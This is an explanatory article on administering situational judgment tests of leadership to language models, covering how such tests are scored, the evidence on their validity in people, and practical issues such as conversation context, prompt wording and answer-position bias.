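# Situational judgment tests of leadership given to language models

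## What a leadership judgment test is and why models are given one

A situational judgment test describes a situation, usually a problem at work, and asks the taker to choose from, rank or rate several possible responses. Employers have used such tests for almost a century. Armed forces and medical schools use them too, mostly to assess qualities, such as leadership, that ordinary multiple-choice exams measure poorly. In the past few years, researchers, companies and managers have begun giving the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

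A leadership judgment test is a situational judgment test whose scenarios put the taker in charge of other people. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015), a chapter written for the US Army, treats the format as a method of measurement that works equally well for teamwork, communication, integrity or technical knowledge. Most of the tests models have taken measure something related to leadership, such as emotional understanding or professional conduct, so a high score on them is not a leadership score, even if the items look similar.

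### The parts of an item

The item below is invented, and so are the ratings that follow it.

> You run a repair depot with eight technicians. Last month you asked Marta, the most experienced, to train a recruit. The recruit now tells you in private that Marta has cancelled most of their sessions, and asks you not to reveal who told you. Marta is also responsible for the depot's most urgent job, due in nine days. What should you do?
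>
> A. Give part of the urgent job to another technician so that Marta has time for the sessions.
>
> B. Tell Marta that the recruit has complained and that the sessions must go ahead.
>
> C. Train the recruit yourself until Marta finishes the urgent job.
>
> D. Hand the training to another technician permanently.

The opening paragraph is the scenario and the lettered lines are the response options. *Literature Summary* (Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy, 2019), a review of test-writing practice for the US Air Force, recommends scenarios of about 100 words and a single action in each option. It also warns against scenarios in which the best response is to gather more information, since almost any test taker will spot that answer.

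Real items look much the same. The National Research Council reprints one about a squad leader whose tired soldiers do not want to put up a tent, though it may rain that night. Another comes from the Tacit Knowledge Inventory for Military Leaders, a US Army test. It puts the test taker in the role of a company commander whose superior lashes out at anyone who brings bad news, and lists eight ways to deal with him.

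No rule book settles which option is best in such cases, so the test needs an answer key, a set of values that determines which options earn points. Suppose a panel of experienced depot managers rated the four options from 1 (very ineffective) to 7 (very effective), with average ratings of 5.8 for A, 2.1 for B, 4.9 for C and 3.4 for D. How a test taker earns points then depends on the answer format.

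In the best-and-worst format, the taker picks the best option and the worst. Anyone who picks A as best and B as worst earns both points, and the ratings of C and D don't affect the score. In the ranking format, the taker puts all four options in order, and the scorer compares that order with the key's order of A, C, D, B. In the rating format, the taker rates every option on the same scale the experts used, and the simplest score is the average difference between the taker's ratings and the key's.

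| Option | Experts' average | One taker's rating | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 4.9 | 4 | 0.9 |
| D | 3.4 | 3 | 0.4 |

This taker's average distance is 0.6, and a smaller distance means a better score. In the best-and-worst format, which allows no ties, the same taker would have lost a point or at least had to reconsider, because B and D both got a 3.

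When test takers rate every option, each scenario produces more data than when they pick only the best and worst, which makes scores more reliable. Sullivan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a test's internal consistency (how far its items agree with one another, where 1 is perfect) was .73 when takers rated every option, .60 when they picked the best and worst, and .24 when they picked only the best. But takers can deliberately distort their answers more easily when rating.

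### Whose judgment makes the key

Test developers most often use an expert key, which they build from experts' ratings. The Human Resources Research Organization, where Sullivan and colleagues work, drafts seven to ten options for a scenario, has at least 15 people with experience of the work rate them all, and keeps the four or five that work best. If an item asks for the best and worst options, the organization often requires a clear statistical gap between the top two. Developers can also derive a key from a theory of leadership, or from the answers associated with good job ratings among current job holders. Both methods are less common, because a theory-based key tends to make the best answer obvious and a key based on job ratings requires a great many job holders.

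A consensus key uses the average ratings of a large group of people, often the test takers themselves, instead of experts' ratings. In *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005) found that the two kinds of key were nearly the same wherever they had enough data to compare them. In their most striking case, the Army leadership test with the bad-tempered superior, they built one key from 355 West Point cadets, who had almost no experience of the Army, and another from 50 lieutenant colonels, who had served an average of 18 years. The two keys correlated .96, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in pattern.

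Even the best quarter of the cadets scored lower than the colonels, though, averaging 0.73 on the test against the colonels' 0.82. Legree and colleagues explain that individual cadets make mistakes in different directions, so the mistakes cancel in the average, which lies close to what experienced officers think.

This result is awkward for anyone testing a language model. If 0.73 and 0.82 are correlations with the key, as the chapter's account of leadership scoring suggests, then a test-taker who submitted the cadets' average ratings would score about 0.96 and beat the typical colonel. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so it may be rather good at producing average opinion.

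Later work suggests that scoring keys from experts and non-experts can agree closely and still differ in how well they predict performance. *Can you crowdsource expertise?* found correlations of .88 to .94 between keys from paid online workers and expert keys on three tests, in medicine, communication and the military. But in *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests*, Martin‐Raugh, Kochert and colleagues (2025) followed 350 people over a year with a test of cross-cultural competence. A key from highly experienced experts predicted the participants' performance somewhat better than keys from online novices or ordinary job holders.

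### "Should" and "would"

The Marta item ends with "What should you do?" This is a knowledge instruction, which asks what one should do or how effective each option is. A behavioural instruction asks what one would do. Changing that one word changes what the test measures. In the pooled studies that the National Research Council reviews, scores correlate about .32 with cognitive ability under knowledge instructions, but only .17 under behavioural instructions. Scores under behavioural instructions correlate more strongly with traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness than scores under knowledge instructions do.

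People can also fake an answer about what they would do. Sullivan and colleagues describe an experiment that asked students what they would do, in which students told to fake scored 0.89 standard deviations above students who answered honestly (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average). When a job or a university place is at stake, asking people what they would do seems to have much the same effect as asking what they should do. Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009), in *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, randomly gave 2,184 candidates for medical college one wording or the other, with the same items, and found no important difference. This is probably because candidates with something to lose answer "would" as if it were "should".

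### Tacit knowledge and criterion validity

Some leadership tests aim to measure more than what a management course teaches. The psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg built theirs around tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from experience and rarely teach or put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) gives it three features: people acquire it with little help, it is about what to do in a particular kind of situation, and it helps them reach their own goals.

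One example is a company commander with a micromanaging superior. He learned to solve problems himself and went to his superior only twice, both times about something he could not handle. A fellow commander who consulted the same superior about routine matters lost his command after 12 months. The first commander had not learned this approach from a manual, and many manuals would advise keeping one's superior informed.

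One way to judge whether a test measures leadership is its criterion validity, the correlation between test scores and a later or separate measure of performance. For example, 200 supervisors might take a test in January and have their leadership rated by their own managers in December. A correlation of 0 would mean that the ratings did not tend to rise or fall with the scores, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they rose in exact step. At .30, supervisors who scored one standard deviation above average on the test would, on average, be rated about a third of a standard deviation above the mean. This tendency would be visible across the 200 supervisors, but the test would still predict any one supervisor's rating poorly. Situational judgment tests in general have a criterion validity slightly below .30.

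The separate measure can be a group's results rather than a manager's opinion. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, had people lead groups of AI agents through a set of problems, then repeatedly assigned the same people at random to lead human groups. Success with the agents correlated .81 with each leader's effect on the human teams' results. This was a live exercise, not a situational judgment test, but it gives an example of a strong criterion, which is a comparison of what groups achieve under different leaders.

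### A taker without a job

The tester sends the language model the instruction, the scenario and the options as text, and the model returns a letter, a ranking or a row of numbers, perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. The tester scores the reply with the key and compares the result with the scores of a group of people, called the norm group. One complete administration in a fresh conversation is called a run, and a tester can do a hundred runs in the time a person needs to take the test once.

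The model then has no depot to run and no Marta to face the next morning. It also has no job appraisals against which anyone could check its score. This matters because criterion validity describes a population. Among people, those who score higher tend to lead somewhat better, but that tendency may depend on things that accompany a high score in people, such as years of dealing with colleagues, and a model can get the same score without them.

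A high score could therefore mean that the model has practical knowledge of leading people, in that it holds information about how people at work respond to what a leader does and applies it to the case described. It could also mean that the model picks the answer most people would approve of, whether or not it works best, which psychologists call the socially desirable answer. Developers train language models first on enormous amounts of text and then towards replies that human raters like, and either stage could teach a model what good management sounds like.

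On the Marta item, the readings make the same prediction, because option A is effective as well as considerate and discreet. Their predictions differ if the scenario adds that only Marta holds the licence for the urgent job, so nobody can take over part of it. Practical knowledge should then lead a model to choose C, while a preference for what sounds supportive might still lead it to choose A. The predictions also differ in cases like that of the micromanaged commander, where the approved answer is arguably wrong.

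The readings are compatible, and people too must get some of their points by recognition. Researchers have not settled what the tests measure in people. *An integrative, systematic review of the situational judgment test literature* (Kepes, Keener and colleagues, 2024) still lists the theory behind the tests and the qualities they capture as topics for future research.

### Who wants to know

Employers have the most immediate worry, because many of them screen applicants with online situational judgment tests, and an applicant can paste each item into a chatbot. Arctic Shores, an assessment company, tested whether ChatGPT could outperform the average candidate, using models that are now several generations old. The choice between the two readings hardly matters here. If a chatbot's answers score well for any reason, the score no longer distinguishes applicants with good judgment from those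 who used a chatbot.

Stehlík (2025), in *Can genAI help people managers lead better?*, gave ChatGPT-5 an established leadership test, the Leadership Judgement Indicator, because he wondered how far such a system could help managers with decisions about their teams. He had read OpenAI's finding that requests for information or advice made up 49% of its chatbot's use. A manager who describes a real employee needs an answer that fits that employee, and an answer that any reader would approve of may not. The manager's country also matters. In PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, Mittelstädt, who gave chatbots a test of social (not leadership) judgment, pointed out that responses to such tests depend heavily on culture and that real interactions with people were still to be examined.

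Other researchers want to evaluate the models themselves. *Measure what Matters* (2025) describes situational judgment tests made for AI systems from the start. A psychologist and a patrol officer checked a sample of the items, and a language model graded the rest.

Some of this interest comes from concern about danger. Many harmful projects are too large for one person, and whoever runs them has to recruit people, divide the work, settle quarrels and persuade doubtful members to stay. A leadership judgment test looks like an easy way to check whether a model has the practical knowledge to organise people for such a project. But evaluators would exaggerate the threat if they mistook recognition of approved answers for practical knowledge, or miss it if they dismissed real practical knowledge as recognition.

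## Choosing a test: what leadership judgment tests predict in people

Anyone choosing a leadership test for a model should first look at what scores on the test have correlated with in people. If managers' scores are unrelated to how well they lead, a model that outscores nine in ten of them has matched the answer key unusually well, but we have learned nothing about leadership.

A useful test has criterion validity and predicts leadership beyond what verbal ability already predicts. People who reason well with words tend to do somewhat better on these tests, and language models reason well with words. If a test were connected with leadership only through verbal ability, a model's high score would add little to what a test of analogies could show.

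Scores must also be reasonably stable. Oostrom, De Soete and Lievens (2015), in *Situational judgment testing*, cite an average correlation of .61 between two sittings of the same test. The average comes from a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies, and only eight were found that reported this correlation. A correlation of .61 means enough noise to limit a test's correlation with even a perfect measure of leadership to about .78 (the square root of .61), and actual correlations are far lower.

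### The pooled evidence

In *Use of situational judgment tests to predict job performance*, McDaniel, Morgeson and colleagues (2001) pooled 102 correlations between test scores and job performance, from 10,640 people, and found an average of .34. In a second meta-analysis, in 2007, McDaniel's group found an average of .20. They also found that adding the tests improved predictions based on cognitive ability and the Big Five personality traits.

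Much of the gap between the 2001 figure of .34 and the 2007 figure of .20 arises because only the 2001 figure is corrected for unreliable performance ratings. Most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. This makes a test's correlation with the ratings smaller than its correlation with actual performance would be. To compensate, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .60, which researchers often assume for a single supervisor, an observed .20 becomes .20 ÷ .77, or .26. On the same assumption, the corrected .34 corresponds to an observed correlation of about .26, which is closer to the 2007 figure of .20.

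Another common correction, for "range restriction", has become controversial. Employers can usually study only the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Meta-analysts have therefore raised their estimates to compensate. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many had raised them too far, partly because many of the underlying studies tested existing staff who had not been selected by test score. Their critique lowered the estimates for several hiring methods, most visibly for tests of cognitive ability. The observed average of .20 doesn't include this correction, so it is the safer starting point.

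All these averages combine tests of very different things. Christian, Edwards and Bradley (2010), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, sorted the studies by what each test was meant to measure. Oostrom and colleagues, citing their count, report that 38% of the tests measured leadership skills, 13% interpersonal skills and 33% a mixture. Tests of leadership and teamwork had relatively high validities, and the National Research Council draws the same conclusion from the literature. A correlation of around .3 counts as relatively high in this field.

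Validity also depends on the medium. Among tests of interpersonal (not leadership) skills, the average validity was .47 when the scenarios were on video and .27 when they were on paper. In one experiment that Oostrom and colleagues describe, reading comprehension helped people on the paper version of a test but hardly helped them on the video version. Some developers of video leadership tests also limit every scenario to leadership, so that a correlation with leadership behaviour is easier to interpret. A language model that reads the scenarios as text is taking the paper version, so a tester should not justify the model's score with evidence from video tests.

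Newer reviews add little on leadership. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (Webster, Paton and Crampton, 2020) reviewed the evidence for medical education. Kepes and colleagues (2024) mapped 524 publications and found six clusters of research, including medicine, emotional intelligence and the assessment of teachers, but none about leadership.

### What a correlation of .3 says about one person

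Take a correlation of .3, which is generous for an observed figure, and a supervisor who scores 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 95% of test takers. The best guess about her performance is the correlation times her score:

0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48

A supervisor with an outstanding test score can be expected to perform only about half a standard deviation above average, which is better than roughly 68% of supervisors.

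Even that forecast is imprecise. Test scores account for only 9% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation, 0.3² = 0.09). The rest reflects things the test does not measure and errors in the ratings. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, about three in ten supervisors with this excellent score will perform below average. With the observed average correlation of .20, the forecast falls to 0.32 standard deviations and the share of variation to 4%.

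A test like this can still be very useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, because small advantages add up over many decisions. It is much less useful for judging a single test-taker, such as one model.

### Four kinds of leadership test

The **Tacit Knowledge Inventory for Managers** is Wagner and Sternberg's business test. One of its scenarios gives the taker six weeks to rewrite a division's policy manual, a job that could help or damage the taker's career. The taker rates ten courses of action from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). These include learning the superiors' views on the policies, and using the job to weaken people in the division who do not support the taker, provided the taker can avoid being obvious about it. The scoring key comes from 13 executives at Fortune 500 companies, all above vice-president level.

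Much of this is about succeeding in a company, which overlaps with leading people but is a different skill. The evidence also leans toward career success. Scores on tacit knowledge tests have shown correlations between .3 and .5 with salary, performance appraisals and the prestige of a person's employer, among other things. The most impressive result in the 2002 review by Hedlund and colleagues is that business executives' scores explained 32% of the variation in their performance on a management simulation, beyond what an IQ test explained. That is several times what the pooled studies suggest, and a simulation is itself a kind of test, so the result is weak evidence about leadership at work.

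The three **Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders** inventories, for platoon leaders, company commanders and battalion commanders, come closer to testing leadership itself. (A US Army battalion has about 700 soldiers in about five companies, each with three or four platoons.) *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998) describes how the research team made them. The team asked 81 officers for a story about something that had taught them about leadership at their level. A panel of military experts kept the lessons that formal training did not cover, and the team then used a survey to select those that best separated experienced officers from novices. The team turned these lessons into scenarios with 5 to 15 response options each, and test takers rate each option from 1 to 9.

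For the expert keys the team went to officers whom the Army had already marked out through its evaluations, promotions and selections. The scoring goes option by option:

points of distance = (taker's rating − experts' average)² ÷ experts' standard deviation

If the experts average 8 and the taker answers 6, the squared difference is 4. The option adds 4 to the taker's distance if the experts largely agreed, with a standard deviation of 1, but only 2 if they disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 2. To get a score, where lower is better, the team summed the distances and divided the total by the typical spread of the taker's own ratings, so that people who used the whole scale were not penalized.

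These inventories come with a usable norm group. Platoon leaders averaged 156 with a standard deviation of 52, so a model with a distance of 104 on that version would be one standard deviation better than the average platoon leader. Company commanders averaged 132 and battalion commanders 72, but they answered different questions, so a score on one version can't be meaningfully compared with the norms for another. The Army printed the inventories in a public report, so they are easy to obtain but could also easily end up in a model's training data.

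Stehlík gave ChatGPT-5 the **Leadership Judgement Indicator**, a commercial test. Its scenarios describe decisions that a leader has to make, and the taker rates four ways of handling each one: decide alone, consult first, seek agreement, or delegate. The scoring key is based on a theory about which style suits which circumstances, and the publisher supplies norms from people in leadership positions. An advantage of a theory-based key is that people can read the theory and dispute it. But a high score shows that the taker applied the theory, which may be wrong. Oostrom and colleagues found that the evidence on whether theory-based keys predict performance was inconsistent.

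Most developers start from **critical incidents**, real events in which somebody's action made things noticeably better or worse. They turn the event into a scenario, and use what people did or might have done as the options. Guenole, Chernyshenko and colleagues, in *Are Predictions based on Situational Judgment Tests Precise Enough for Feedback*, built a leadership test this way. They collected incidents from 59 people with extensive leadership experience in fields from banking to transport, drafted 94 scenarios, and kept 36, three for each of 12 skills such as developing people or gathering information. Test-takers pick the most and least effective of four options.

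The researchers built their scoring key from colleagues' ratings of the test-takers, which is unusual. The 268 managers who took the test, all from one pharmaceutical company, were also rated on the same 12 skills by their own managers, peers and subordinates. Picking an option as "most effective" earned a point if the managers who chose it tended to have higher ratings, and picking it as "least effective" earned a point if they tended to have lower ratings. To avoid circularity, the researchers scored each manager with a key computed from all the others. They judged that scores on a skill correlated with colleagues' ratings of that skill closely enough to be useful as feedback. Their standard was modest, since earlier researchers had defended correlations as low as .11 as useful.

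The advantage of such a key for testing a model is that it could give no credit for an answer that everyone approves of, if the managers who gave that answer turned out to have worse ratings. An expert key can do this only if the experts recognize that the answer is poor. But a key based on ratings reflects one company and its people's opinions of one another.

| Test | Answer format | Key | Comparison group | Evidence in people |
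|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge Inventory for Managers | Rate every option, 1 to 7 | 13 senior executives | Managers, business students, undergraduates | Mostly pay, appraisals and career success |
| Tacit Knowledge for Military Leaders | Rate every option, 1 to 9 | Officers with outstanding records | 562 officers at three ranks | Small correlations with some colleagues' ratings |
| Leadership Judgement Indicator | Rate four decision styles | Theory of when each style fits | People in leadership positions | Inconsistent for theory-based keys in general |
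| Guenole and colleagues' test | Pick most and least effective of four | Colleagues' ratings of the takers | 268 managers in one company | Scores go with ratings of the same skill |

Tests written for hiring may also leave out the tacit knowledge a tester wants to measure. QIC-WD's *Situational Judgment Tests*, a guide for public agencies, advises against asking about anything that recruits will learn in training or on the job. That is sensible for applicants, but tacit knowledge is what experienced leaders have learned on the job, so a hiring test that follows this advice could miss most of it.

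### The study of 562 officers

The military inventories have been tested the most thoroughly, and Hedlund and colleagues report the work in enough detail for readers to dispute their conclusions. The researchers visited 44 battalions at six Army posts. In each battalion, all the available officers met and spent three to four hours on the tests. Complete data came from 368 platoon leaders, 163 company commanders and 31 battalion commanders. The officers took the inventory for their own rank, the business managers' inventory, and a verbal ability test of analogies and synonyms.

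The officers also rated one another. Raters compared each officer with all the others of that rank they had known, on a seven-point scale from best to worst. They gave separate ratings for overall leadership, dealing with people and getting the task done. Typically, a platoon leader was rated by one superior and two peers, a company commander by one superior, three peers and two subordinates, and a battalion commander by one superior and three subordinates.

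The table gives the correlations between total scores on the military inventory and ratings of overall leadership. The signs are reversed from the original, so a positive number means officers with more tacit knowledge got better ratings.

| Rank | Superiors' ratings | Peers' ratings | Subordinates' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leaders | .14 | .08, not significant | Not collected |
| Company commanders | Not significant | .19 | Not significant |
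| Battalion commanders | .42 | Not collected | Not significant |

The separate ratings show a similar pattern. Platoon leaders' scores correlated .20 with their superiors' ratings of how they dealt with people and .14 with ratings of how they handled tasks. Company commanders' scores correlated .20 with their peers' ratings of how they handled tasks.

In a sense, the inventories predicted effectiveness at every level, as the report's summary states, but they predicted different raters' ratings at different ranks. For company commanders, the total score did not predict superiors' ratings. The researchers then looked for groups of related questions and found one about managing the boss, which correlated .17 with superiors' overall ratings. Another, about motivating and developing subordinates, correlated .15 with subordinates' ratings of how the commander handled tasks. The pattern is plausible,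 since each group of raters seems to respond to the part of the job it sees. But the researchers found it only after regrouping the questions using the same officers' answers, so it needs to be tested on a new sample.

The correlation of .42 for battalion commanders comes from 24 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .02 to .70.

For anyone thinking about language models, the more important result is how much the military inventory added to the other tests. The researchers first predicted the ratings from verbal ability and the business inventory, then added the military inventory. For platoon leaders rated by superiors, adding it raised the explained share of variation from 2% to 4% for overall leadership and from 1% to 5% for dealing with people. For company commanders rated by peers, the share for overall leadership rose from 4% to 10%. All the increases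 were between two and six percentage points. There were too few battalion commanders for the same analysis.

So the military test measured something that verbal ability did not, and it had a small connection with how colleagues saw an officer's leadership. Verbal ability alone was a poor guide. Higher verbal ability was associated with slightly better ratings from superiors for handling tasks among platoon leaders, but with worse ratings from both subordinates and peers among company commanders. The number of months an officer had spent in the job did not predict the ratings.

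The business managers' inventory did no better with junior officers, showing no significant correlation with any rating of platoon leaders or company commanders. It did correlate .36 with subordinates' ratings of how battalion commanders handled tasks. Hedlund and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that this is because running a battalion largely means managing a complex system. A language model's high score on the inventory should therefore count as only weak evidence of its judgment in settings as different from a Fortune 500 company as a platoon is.

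Several features of the design make even the small correlations hard to interpret. Hedlund and colleagues point out that the experts behind the key had risen through evaluations written by their superiors, so officers who answered like them could be expected to please their own superiors. They also mention questions on which officers who answered more like the experts got worse ratings. The raters also hardly agreed with one another. Superiors' and peers' overall ratings of the same platoon leader correlated .39, and superiors' and subordinates' ratings of the same battalion commander correlated .03. Superiors and subordinates may well want different things from a commander, in which case no single number can measure leadership effectiveness.

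Hedlund and colleagues did not measure what the units achieved, but they recommend that later research use organizational performance as a criterion. That would bring the evidence closer to that of Weidmann and colleagues, who compared the same leaders across different teams.

With a correlation of .14, a platoon leader who does 1.6 standard deviations better than average on the inventory has an expected overall rating from superiors about 0.22 standard deviations above average. The inventory accounts for 2% of the variation in these ratings.

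### Is there such a thing as practical intelligence?

Besides seeking a better test for officers, Sternberg and his colleagues argue that people differ in practical intelligence, the ability to pursue one's goals by adapting to one's surroundings, changing them or leaving for better ones. They hold that this ability is largely separate from what IQ tests measure. That claim is disputed, and the dispute affects how to interpret a model's score. A good score in one setting is some reason to expect competence in others if tacit knowledge tests measure a general practical ability, but a much weaker reason if they measure general intelligence plus local knowledge.

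Sternberg argues that practical problems differ from exam questions, so people who do well at one may not do well at the other. An exam question is fully defined, supplies all the necessary information, and has one right answer. A practical problem usually has to be noticed and defined first, lacks some of the information, and has several acceptable solutions, each with drawbacks. The 2002 review by Hedlund and colleagues cites racetrack gamblers whose skill at predicting odds involved complicated reasoning but was unrelated to their IQ, and grocery shoppers who could work out the best value on the shelf but did worse on a written arithmetic test.

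The test results seemed to fit this theory. Tacit knowledge scores had near-zero correlations with verbal reasoning among undergraduates, managers and salespeople, and with the US armed services' aptitude battery among Air Force recruits. In a study of children in Kenya, the correlation with general intelligence was negative, perhaps because children who put more effort into practical skills put less into school. Tacit knowledge scores also correlated only weakly with most personality measures.

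The psychologist Linda Gottfredson attacked this case in 2003, arguing that Sternberg's group had claimed far more than its evidence supported. She said the supporting studies were few, often relied on unusually able people, and conflicted with decades of research linking general intelligence to performance across many kinds of jobs. She thought tacit knowledge was more likely to be knowledge of particular jobs than the product of a second general intelligence.

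McDaniel and colleagues had already suggested that the managers' inventory might appear unrelated to intelligence because some of its takers were Yale undergraduates. Nearly everyone at Yale does well on intelligence tests, so their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything else. The later Army results somewhat support this explanation. Scores on the military inventory correlated .18 with the analogies test among platoon leaders and .25 among company commanders, which the researchers acknowledged departed from earlier findings. The pooled correlation of .32 between cognitive ability and situational judgment tests with knowledge instructions also supports the explanation.

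McDaniel and Deborah Whetzel raised a different objection in 2005, arguing that most situational judgment tests measure several things at once. Getting an item right may take some reasoning, agreeableness and job experience, in proportions that vary between items. The total score is a useful mixture of these, but calling it practical intelligence doesn't explain it.

Evidence about the tests' internal structure does not settle this. *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects* found mainly overall differences between candidates, rather than separate skills or reactions to particular situations. A single general ability could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that helps a taker on every item, including general intelligence. In the Army study, one common factor best described the platoon leaders' answers, while describing the company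 commanders' answers took four.

Sternberg replied to Gottfredson the same year. He defended the theory as the product of a broad research programme, of which tacit knowledge tests were one part, and maintained that practical intelligence supplements general intelligence and was never meant to replace it. The Army study gives this reply some support, because the military inventory kept its small predictive value after the researchers controlled for verbal ability. But the study would have found the same result if the inventory measured only knowledge of Army life.

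A better test of generality is whether people who know how to succeed in one organization also know how to succeed in another. Scores on the military and business inventories correlated .36 among platoon leaders, .32 among company commanders, and close to zero among the 31 battalion commanders. Hedlund and colleagues took the first two correlations as a sign of an underlying ability to pick up tacit knowledge, but general intelligence could have produced some of the correlation, since both inventories were related to the analogies test. On this evidence, anyone testing whether a model understands a particular kind of organization should choose a test written for that kind.

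According to Sternberg, much of practical skill lies in noticing that there is a problem and working out what it is, but a situational judgment test states the problem and lists possible solutions. His group later gave business students at the University of Michigan both situational judgment items and longer cases, each with a page or two of background plus memos, financial reports and emails. For each case, the students had to write down the main problem, the information they had relied on and what they would do. In the first class analysed, both kinds of task improved on admission test scores and undergraduate grades as predictors of the students' coursework and consulting projects, and the cases improved on them more.

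## Giving the test to a model and scoring its answers

A situational judgment test written for people comes with instructions, an answer sheet and often a norm group. It is designed for someone who reads the instructions once, remembers them, answers every item and takes the test one time. A language model may do none of this, so the tester has to make decisions that don't arise when testing people, and some of these decisions can change the score considerably.

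*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure in enough detail to serve as a worked example. The study gave a test of teamwork, not leadership, to five chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ChatGPT running GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and the assistant of the search company You.com. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are out of date, but anyone who tests a current model faces the same decisions.

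The test describes 12 situations that could come up in almost any working team, such as a reliable colleague whose performance suddenly drops. Each has four response options, and the test taker picks the best and the worst. The test's developers, Thomas Gatzka and Judith Volmer, built an expert key from effectiveness ratings by 109 team development consultants, who had almost 16 years of experience on average. They release the key only on request, so the chatbots had probably not seen it.

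A taker gets a point for each keyed best option picked as best and each keyed worst option picked as worst. The taker loses a point for picking the keyed worst option as best or the keyed best as worst, and any other choice scores zero. With 24 choices, scores run from -24 to +24, and random guessing averages 0. If the Marta item were on this test, with A as the keyed best option and B as the worst, a taker who answered "C best, B worst" would get one point, and one who answered "B best, D worst" would lose one.

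### One conversation or twelve

A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. If a tester repeats the test in the same conversation, the model can copy its previous answers, which makes the runs agree even if its judgment is inconsistent. Mittelstädt and colleagues therefore opened a new conversation for each of their ten runs per chatbot. Within a run, though, all 12 situations shared one conversation, so the chatbot's context for the last situation included the other eleven and its answers to them.

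Keeping earlier questions in the conversation is a fair imitation of a human sitting, since people remember earlier items too. But earlier answers can influence later ones. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models, all now old, a personality questionnaire with and without the earlier questions in the conversation. Most models answered more consistently when the earlier questions were included. When the researchers varied the wording of the answer options, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores matched across three runs on only 12% of the questions if it was given each question alone, and on 70% if it was also given the earlier ones. Including the earlier questions also changed the models' answers, especially those of the two GPT models.

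Scores can also drift during a long conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. Their scores hardly varied across 50 separate conversations, but four of the five models scored higher as a single conversation went on, even though the exchanges between questionnaires were neutral.

It is safer to start a fresh conversation for every situation and give the full instructions each time. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, where they gave nine models seven questionnaires about personality and moral attitudes and sent every item as a separate request. A tester who prefers to present all the situations in one conversation, as a person would take the test, can at least vary their order and check whether a model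 answers the same situation differently when it comes early than when it comes late.

### Exact wording

People who took the teamwork test read the instructions once. Mittelstädt and colleagues worried that a model would lose track of instructions from the start of a long conversation, so they asked the chatbots after every situation to choose one best and one worst option. Some replies still avoided a clear choice or named two options instead of one, but a reminder fixed this every time.

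Testers should publish the exact wording they used, in the original language. Mittelstädt and colleagues gave the chatbots their repeated request in German but quote it in two slightly different English versions, so anyone repeating the study has to guess some of the wording. *English Translation of the SJT-TW* (Freudenstein, Remmert and colleagues, 2020), the official English version of the test, also warns people taking it that a situation may lack certain details and asks them to choose what they generally consider best anyway. A model that never sees this warning might reasonably reply that the best choice depends on the missing details.

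Small changes in a prompt's wording used to affect models' scores a great deal. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), three prompts with the same meaning produced significantly different personality scores for the same model. Newer models are less sensitive to wording, though to varying degrees. When Shao and colleagues tried two equivalent sets of instructions, GPT-5.4's answers changed little, while some other models' answers changed more, sometimes mainly in one language. They used the first set in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models may explain some of the changes.

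The role a scenario gives the model may matter more than the scenario's phrasing. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 dilemmas, each with two legitimate options and no answer key. The models preferred the more secular option, or the one that gave people more say over their own lives, 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. The dilemmas also differed between the roles, so the role may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who changes "What should you do?" to "What should this manager do?" can't assume that the norms for the first question apply to the second.

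### The order of situations and options

Mittelstädt and colleagues used the original order of situations in the first run and nine random orders after that, the same nine for every chatbot. They do not mention shuffling the four options within each situation, though that is probably the more important precaution. A model that tends to pick the first option gets unearned points wherever the keyed best option comes first.

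Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with a general knowledge exam. They put the right answer to every question in position A, then in position B, and so on, and compared the percentages of correct answers. When the models answered without reasoning first, the smallest one scored 15 points higher with the right answer in its best position than in its worst. For GPT-5.2 the gap was under 4 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no gap.

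*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on the US law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, so they seem to have been guessing rather than favouring options in a particular position.

The two best options on a judgment test can be nearly as good as each other, unlike those on an exam with one right answer, so a slight preference for a certain position in the list could determine which option a model picks. Didenko and colleagues kept the order of options fixed in the dilemmas they wrote, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where a simple check of the wording could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore have looked strongly secular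 and freedom-loving. Their pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the records to show how small an effect it could have detected.

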